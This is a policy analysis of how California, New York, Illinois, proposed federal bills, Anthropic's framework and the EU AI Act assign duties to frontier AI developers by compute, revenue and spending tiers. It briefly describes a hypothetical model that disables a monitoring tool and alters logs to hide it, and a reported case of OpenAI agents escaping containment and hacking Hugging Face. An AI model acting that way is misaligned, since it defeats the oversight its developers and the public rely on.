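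Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability to pay. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing can afford compliance staff more easily than a company with $500 million in sales and $600 million in costs. Appenzeller and Perault themselves warn that, because training is so expensive, revenue can mislead about what a startup can spend on compliance. Their examples suggest that startups lack lawyers and time more often than money, and a company with $2 billion can pay for both.

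Revenue is a weaker measure of danger than compute because it gives no information about the model. Two laboratories could train identical models and have different duties because one also earns revenue from advertising. Compute is an imperfect measure too. Appenzeller said it was hard to connect a model's size with its safety, since a small model trained on a narrow subject can be very good at it.

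A model earns nothing while its developer is still testing it or using it only inside the company, even though thieves could steal its weights or the model could escape control during that period. Revenue also doesn't measure free use. a16z presents revenue as a sign of a product's impact in the market, but a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download may have millions of users and almost no sales, so a revenue test would treat it as small.

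### Research spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a test that would cover a laboratory before it had any product. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue for entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether it has duties. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar who has written about liability for harm from AI.

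Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model, so rules about individual models would miss them. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance when a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons works with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

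They also considered tying the rules directly to dangerous abilities, but advise against it for now because researchers disagree about how to measure those abilities and developers would have a reason not to look for them.

The sample wording in one proposal covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and under the proposal a law could count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

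Counting planned spending removes most of the delay in the revenue test. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example had planned in January 2026 to spend $1.2 billion that year on building its first model. The Carnegie test would have covered it immediately, a year before its first sale and three years before it entered California's large tier. A laboratory could plan to spend $990 million and then overspend, but its actual spending would bring it under the test the next January.

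The test can also reach laboratories below the compute threshold. If a laboratory spends 90 percent of a $1 billion budget on work before the final training run, the remaining $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, too few for California to treat it as a frontier developer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that companies could split their research among several firms to keep each one under $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks, for example through banking's rules on common control, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier.

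They find it harder to answer the objection that a spending test would miss cheap but dangerous models. If many people could build a model that helped make biological weapons, regulating only the biggest spenders wouldn't be enough. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and need supervision, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

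In its yearly review of the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must aim for a definition of large frontier developer that fits "well-resourced" companies. That instruction favours a spending test over a revenue test, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers is well resourced in the ordinary sense. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue is the simpler test, but outsiders would have trouble checking either, because private companies don't have to publish their sales or their research budgets.

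## What California, New York and Illinois require of each tier

Lawmakers in New York and Illinois borrowed most of their text from California, so a frontier developer's duties depend more on its tier than on its state. The table compares the three statutes, using AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's final text of SB 315.

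| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Warn an authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
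| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | All | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each model | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
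| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large only | No | No | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
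| General start date | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives incident reports | | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the attorney general |
| Who can sue for civil penalties | | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

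A small frontier developer's transparency report must include seven items, none of which concerns the model's dangers: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put these in the model card it would probably publish anyway. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

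The frontier AI framework takes much more work. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so it can be liable for breaking an ambitious promise. Developers in both tiers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the originals for five years.

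The incident rules cover only four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only deception is reportable before harm occurs, so a startup whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

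### Civil penalties stop at the large tier

A small frontier developer has a legal duty to publish a transparency report, report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for neglecting these duties. California's penalty clause begins "A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", and the Illinois clause opens the same way. New York's attorney general may seek a penalty when "a large frontier developer fails" to meet its duties.

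New York and Illinois also have a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. Only large frontier developers have to file one, so the penalty doesn't apply to small ones either.

The gap may be a drafting accident. California's legislators added lighter duties for small developers late in the bill's passage, and the penalty clause may have kept its old wording, which New York and Illinois then copied. The bill's official subject is still "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". But legislators rewrote the clause in the same period to cut the maximum penalty, so they had a chance to widen it.

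The penalties are modest even for large companies. New York's maximums were ten times higher before this year's amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably matter more to large companies than the fine.

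In California, a covered employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliating against whistleblowing, recover attorney's fees and ask the court for an injunction. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections cover reports of dangers from any foundation model the company develops, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

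California's whistleblower protections for frontier AI cover few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The final text covers only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A startup of 20 people may have no such employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. Illinois uses the same narrow definition but also amended its existing Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

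Broader statutes might fill part of the gap. California's unfair competition law lets prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general can take companies to court over repeated illegal conduct. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a case when the AI statute itself penalises only large developers. New York's new office can also write rules that add reporting requirements for small developers as well as large ones, without a new law, but it would have the same trouble making the small ones comply.

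### Illinois and the first mandatory audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act covers the same developers as the California and New York laws, and its duties start in two stages. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market.

From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report incidents, avoid false statements and follow the whistleblower rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer is a private company, the statement must name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years, so a startup entering the large tier has to reveal its main investors to the state. Large developers also pay a fee, which is a share of the cost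 of running the law. If that cost were $5 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000.

Illinois's framework and audit requirements don't take effect until 1 January 2028. So for a year, large developers must summarise assessments they carried out under a framework Illinois doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework and New York will from 2027.

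The audit is the main difference from the other two states. Once a year, a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and limit note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

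Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits "safety audits of frontier AI models". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as audits of compliance, which is closer to the text. The auditor checks whether the company met the section of the act on frameworks and transparency, and doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe. A company that set its threshold for biological risk far too high could get a clean report if it applied that threshold faithfully. Still, the auditor has access to unredacted documents and is likely to notice things that a reader of the public version would miss.

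Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act still do not. But by mid-September Newsom had signed further bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), so SB 53 may no longer be California's only law relevant to audits.

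In Illinois, a startup that grows into the large tier after 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. None of the three states gives a similar grace period for the framework. Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that rule requires independent audits too. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting.

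### One release by a small frontier developer

A hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco has 60 employees, $40 million in revenue for 2026 and customers in all three states. On 1 February 2027 it starts a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 25,000 rented H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run takes 139 days and costs about $167 million.

The laboratory becomes a frontier developer on the first day, because it intends to pass the threshold. Its duties don't change when the total crosses 10^26 operations around 28 May. It doesn't have to notify anyone, write a safety plan or test the model for dangerous capabilities. Its immediate duties are to post a notice of whistleblower rights at work or send staff a written one every year, and not to enforce any contract that stops safety staff from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general.

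Training ends on 20 June. Over the summer, the laboratory's engineers use the model to write code, and two outside firms test it. Neither activity counts as deployment, defined as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The laboratory could keep using the model internally for years without publishing a transparency report. A large frontier developer doing the same would have to send the states regular summaries of any assessment it made of the risks.

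The laboratory opens the model to customers on 1 September and publishes its transparency report, which can be a single page, the same day. If the outside testers found that the model gives unusually good advice on making toxins, the laboratory doesn't have to publish that finding. If it chooses to discuss catastrophic risk, it must not say anything materially false, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Its lawyer might well advise it to leave the subject out to avoid the risk of making a false statement.

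In November, the laboratory puts the model through another round of reinforcement learning. The laboratory must publish a new transparency report if this has "substantially modified" the model. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide this, but a small one has no framework and the statutes don't define the phrase, so the easiest course is to publish a new report.

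At 10 a.m. on Monday 6 December, an engineer finds that the model, while doing ordinary work for the company, switched off a monitoring tool and altered the logs to hide it. The company's managers conclude that this deception materially increases catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. They have until 10 a.m. on Thursday to report it to New York and Illinois, and until 21 December to report it to California. If they thought someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they would have to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The reports are short and give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description of what happened.

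All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public won't see them. Officials will publish only anonymised, combined information, in yearly reports that begin in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. With few frontier developers reporting, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep companies anonymous.

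If the managers kept quiet instead, none of the three acts would let a state fine them. Much would depend on whether the engineer counted as a covered employee and was willing to go to the authorities. The managers would also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since news of the incident could scare off investors.

If the model sold well and the laboratory earned $600 million in 2027, it would enter the large tier on 1 January 2028. From that day it would need a framework in all three states and a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois audit requirement would apply from 31 March. A company expecting such growth would be wise to start writing its framework the previous summer. The laboratory would probably still not be penalized for failing to report in December 2027, because it was a small frontier developer when the reporting deadlines passed.

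### The first eleven months in California

No one appears to have reported any civil penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026.

The most prominent test so far involved a large developer, OpenAI, whose agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The decision fits the law's definitions. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the hack was far smaller than the billion-dollar disasters the law covers. Deception might have qualified, but only if it targeted OpenAI's own controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

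The same reading would apply to a startup whose agents broke into another company's systems. This weakens one of the main reasons for giving small frontier developers any duties. Their transparency reports contain nothing about danger, so incident reports are the only routine way for the state to learn that one of their models is dangerous. Yet the definition leaves out the kind of incident that has happened. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, says California will need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

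It isn't clear whether any small frontier developer has published a transparency report because of SB 53. California doesn't require frontier developers to register or to send the state their transparency reports, so it has no official list of them. New York and Illinois will publish lists, but only of large frontier developers. There may also be very few small ones. Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which runs to mid-2025, included none from a developer with small revenue. A startup could have crossed the threshold since then without anyone outside the company knowing.

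The California Department of Technology is conducting its first review of who the law covers. It took comments on the law's definitions until 1 June 2026 and may publish the responses with the names of those who sent them. Its recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An entry in the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026, and the department doesn't appear to have published any recommendations since.

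In its review, the department can only advise on which developers SB 53 should cover. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, according to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. Ziosi counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

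The instructions to the department also point towards covering fewer startups. The department must recommend definitions that fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The natural way to do this is to keep raising the 10^26 threshold, which would exempt startups that catch up with older models. The legislature left any danger from those models for future legislation to address.

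New legislation may come before the review has any effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill is not law. Congress could also change the review, because the department must follow any federal definition as far as it suits the purposes of SB 53.

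## Proposed federal rules and the labs they would reach

Several proposals in Congress would create a national law on frontier AI, each dividing developers differently from the states. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The lowest of the bill's three tiers has no size test, so Obernolte was only partly right when he said, as Ripon Advance reported, that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

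### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The lowest tier covers every frontier developer, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. A developer enters the large tier if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. The bill as the U.S. House of Representatives published it counts spending on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The cost of running a finished model for customers is not on the list.

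The revenue thresholds are three-year totals. The $50 million threshold works out to less than $17 million a year, so almost any company that had spent $1 billion on AI and had a product on sale would exceed it. Companies would check their status on the first day of each month, whereas the states' test is annual and based on the previous calendar year. Companies in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

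| Duty | Lowest tier that owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Tell the police, or a similar agency, of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery |
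| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after entering the tier if that is later |
| Hire an independent auditor to check compliance with the framework | Large | Same dates, then yearly |
| File a disclosure statement naming major owners, and pay a fee | Large | Same dates, then yearly |
| Send the department summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months |
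| Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate | Very large | One year after the department licenses a verifier with room for clients, or 90 days after entering the tier if that is later |

The lowest tier looks much like California's, but the bill's wider definition of a critical safety incident would matter to a startup. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count whether or not anyone got hurt. California officials decided that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not reportable under SB 53. It probably would have been reportable under this bill, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

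The FRONTIER Act also differs in its penalties, which apply to any frontier developer and reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. In the earlier example, the San Francisco laboratory's managers could have kept quiet about a deceptive model without risking a fine under any of the three state laws, but under this bill 30 days of silence could bring fines of up to $30 million.

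Every frontier developer would also have to state in its transparency report how far it used outsiders to assess the model, which California requires only of large developers. A small developer still wouldn't have to publish what the outsiders found, because the bill requires results only from assessments made under a framework, and small developers don't need one.

In the large tier, the framework would have to cover nine topics similar to those in the state laws, but companies would have less freedom over its content because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment. The 90-day grace period would help growing companies, since the states allow none for the framework. A laboratory that entered the tier on 1 May would have until 30 July to publish its framework, hire its auditor and register. The first audit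 could therefore begin on the day the framework was published, when there would be little compliance to check.

The audit in the large tier covers only whether the company followed its own plan, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier in the top tier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to describe how it was correcting any faults. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

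The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is hard to reconcile with its own criteria. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, which are mostly reasons to lower the thresholds. The criteria also include inflation, which does justify an increase.

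### Emergency orders

The bill's most severe power would apply to every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too immediate. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide it. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. If the Secretary made a full written finding while it was still in effect, a final order could replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew that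 order with a new finding each time.

A lab could face up to 135 days of restrictions before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. For the first 45 days, it could challenge the order in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company that breaks an order could be penalized up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully break one could face up to ten years in prison.

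These powers would hurt a startup more than a large company. Google could withdraw one model and sell another, but a laboratory with a single model and no other income might lose its customers or its next round of investment in 45 days. But a model that is about to cause a catastrophe is equally urgent whoever built it. Under the bill, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing, and Commerce would have to lift an order once the risk had passed.

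An order would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning or merging the model's weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This comes closer to regulating distillation than anything in the state laws. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. An unrelated startup that had already downloaded the weights might have a copy of a restricted model without being required to stop using it.

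### Anthropic's framework and the 10^25 line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would be in the top tier of any of these schemes. Its own proposal (Anthropic, 2026) recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, unlike California's.

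A covered developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a safety framework, a document on each significantly more capable model, and a risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to engage an outside evaluator, who could publish a critical review. It would also have to run a security programme and report known distillation attacks on its models. The proposal has no lighter tier, so a company just below the threshold would have no obligations under it, even if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

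David Sacks, a venture investor who served as President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, objected to a threshold as low as 10^25. Taken alone, that threshold would reach small companies. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier, and three startups had already trained such models by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI.

The compute threshold doesn't apply alone. A startup that spent $14 million on a 10^25-operation training run and had few customers would meet neither money test and have no duties. For a company spending $1 billion a year, such a run costs less than a week's budget, so the money test excludes more companies than the compute threshold does. The compute threshold mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI but train only small models.

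The financial test answers Sacks's objection for most startups, but not for a company with high revenue and a modest model. a16z cites a company that reached a $500 million run rate with tens of employees. If such a company trained its own model with 10^25 operations, it could enter the full regime despite its small staff. The financial test also removes much of the reason for lowering the compute threshold. Anthropic suggests that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, but if it does, a startup with little money could train one and still be exempt. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps later adopting a threshold based on what models can do.

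### What "and" and "or" do to a laboratory without revenue

The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that sells nothing stays out of it whether it spends $2 billion or $20 billion. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it could cover the same laboratory on the basis of its research budget alone.

The choice between "and" and "or" also determines how high the thresholds need to be. Because the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both, it can set its revenue threshold very low, at $50 million over three years. If the bill said "or", almost every frontier developer with paying customers would count as large. Anthropic's thresholds have to be high because meeting either one is enough.

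In practice, the $50 million condition mainly exempts companies that have chosen not to sell anything yet, since few others could spend $1 billion on AI and take in less than $50 million over three years. Removing the condition would bring laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence under the rules, if they trained a large enough model, and change little for anyone else.

### Four invented laboratories

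Four hypothetical companies show how far the proposals diverge from each other and from California's SB 53.

Laboratory A has no revenue. It spent $2.5 billion over three years, including $1.2 billion last year, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Laboratory B took in $120 million over three years and spent $1.1 billion, including $600 million last year. It trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Laboratory C earns $700 million a year from AI products built on its own model, which it trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. Laboratory D is a small subsidiary of a group that earns $80 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over three years, including $5 billion last year. D trained its own model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

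| Laboratory | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no sales, heavy spending | Small frontier developer | Lowest tier | Full duties |
| B: modest sales, $1.1 billion spent over three years | Small frontier developer | Large | No duties |
| C: high sales, smaller model | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
| D: subsidiary of a very large group | Large frontier developer | Very large, if the group counts as an affiliate | Full duties, if the group's money counts |

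Lab A is the clearest case of a capable lab that a revenue test spares. It could stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act for as long as investors were willing to fund it without revenue. If it began selling $10 million of access a month, it would pass $50 million in the sixth month, enter the large tier on the first day of the seventh, and have 90 days to publish a framework. California would still treat it as small, since its annual revenue of $120 million would be far below the state's $500 million threshold.

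B has the fewest duties under Anthropic's proposal and the most under the FRONTIER Act, although its model is larger than C's. Its spending passes the bill's three-year threshold but has never reached $1 billion in one year. A company can also leave a higher tier when its three-year total falls. Suppose B had spent $150 million in the earliest year and $350 million in the middle one. If it spent only $30 million next year, its total would fall to $980 million, and it would return to the lowest tier while still selling the same model.

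Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would cover C, whatever its revenue, because its 4 × 10^25 operations are less than half their compute threshold. Whether C ought to have duties depends on what its model can do, and neither its revenue nor its compute is enough to determine that.

D's result depends on how the rules are worded. California counts the revenue of any company that controls D, directly or through others. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate only as a company that controls another, or shares common control with it, "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, D would be very large if its parent held its shares through a holding company, but in the lowest tier if the parent owned them directly. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this. The bill also refers to its definitions by letter although they are numbered, which suggests haste. Congress could easily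 correct both problems. Anthropic's scope rules don't mention affiliates.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would remove most of these distinctions. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. It has no revenue or spending test. A, B and D would have the same duties and C would have none. The bill treats training runs of the same size as equally risky whoever pays for them, but B would have to meet the same obligations as a company a hundred times richer.

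### Anthropic's draft bill and the Massachusetts bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the June framework into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft kept the framework's scope, it would cover A and C but not B.

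The argument over Anthropic's draft bill was mostly about how the government could act against a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block one. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce acts first and the court reviews later. Cimino defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, though the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has long called for stricter rules, answered that the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Anthropic's draft would better protect a small laboratory from a mistaken order, but it would give the public less protection from that laboratory's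 models.

The other dispute was over evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, they would register with Commerce, but the department would not license them or set standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This would suit a company with little money for compliance, but it would make the checks less useful. The FRONTIER Act partly shares this weakness. It requires verifiers of very large developers to hold a licence, but the auditor of a large developer such as B only has to demonstrate competence and have no financial tie to the company.

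Anthropic and OpenAI also took opposite sides on a Massachusetts bill with AI safety provisions, which went to a conference committee to settle differences between the two chambers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supported the bill, as did the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project. OpenAI objected, suggested legislators consider yearly third-party audits like those in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. Both companies are far above any size threshold, so their disagreement is little guide to what startups want. No one appears to have reported the committee's decision.

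### Pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt many state rules, meaning that states could not make or enforce them. The ban covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic co-sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. The bill's wording is less clear, since it forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", and a company and a state might disagree about whether a law from 2025 is new.

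For a small frontier developer, the bill would replace three transparency reports and three incident systems with one of each, but it would also subject the developer to federal penalties and emergency orders. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could still enforce them by suing developers for penalties, and could choose to receive the federal reports.

The summary says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". But the clause matches the subjects the Act covers much more closely than the developers it covers. The federal duties apply only to companies above 10^26 operations, whereas the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. California couldn't require C to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, even though C would have no federal duties. A state also couldn't require a laboratory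 like A, which has billions of dollars and no customers, to write a framework. Only Congress could require one, by changing the law.

The bill leaves alone general laws that don't target AI developers, rules on how people use AI, protections for children, and states' own purchases of AI. It has no whistleblower section, and the three pre-empted subjects don't include protecting employees, so the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive.

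In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader forerunner to the FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws has no end date. The June draft also would have protected whistleblowers, with double back pay for employees who suffered retaliation, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

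Anthropic argues in its June framework that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposes. By that test, the FRONTIER Act is strong on blocking dangerous models but weak on coverage, because A and C would escape most or all of its duties. The leaked draft would have pre-empted state rules in the same three areas. Anthropic has since told lawmakers it will rewrite that part, and Cimino said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its model.

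### Where the bills stand

As of December 2026, none of these federal proposals is law. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that a month after the FRONTIER Act went to committee, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup, where the committee would amend and vote on the bill. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributes the lack of agreement in Congress to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

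The tiers above come from the July text, and the revised version that Trahan summarized in November may have different ones. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could produce a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to expect a light-touch compromise. Such a compromise could keep the pre-emption clause but weaken the duties meant to justify it,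 leaving A and B with fewer duties than they have now.

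## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and startup providers

California's law and the federal proposals classify laboratories A to D differently, but all four have passed the threshold for the strictest model rules in the EU's AI Act. Their training runs range from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, and the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25. The Act has no revenue or spending test and doesn't exempt small firms. Laboratory C, which has no duties in California, would have the same duties in Europe as D, whose parent group earns $80 billion a year.

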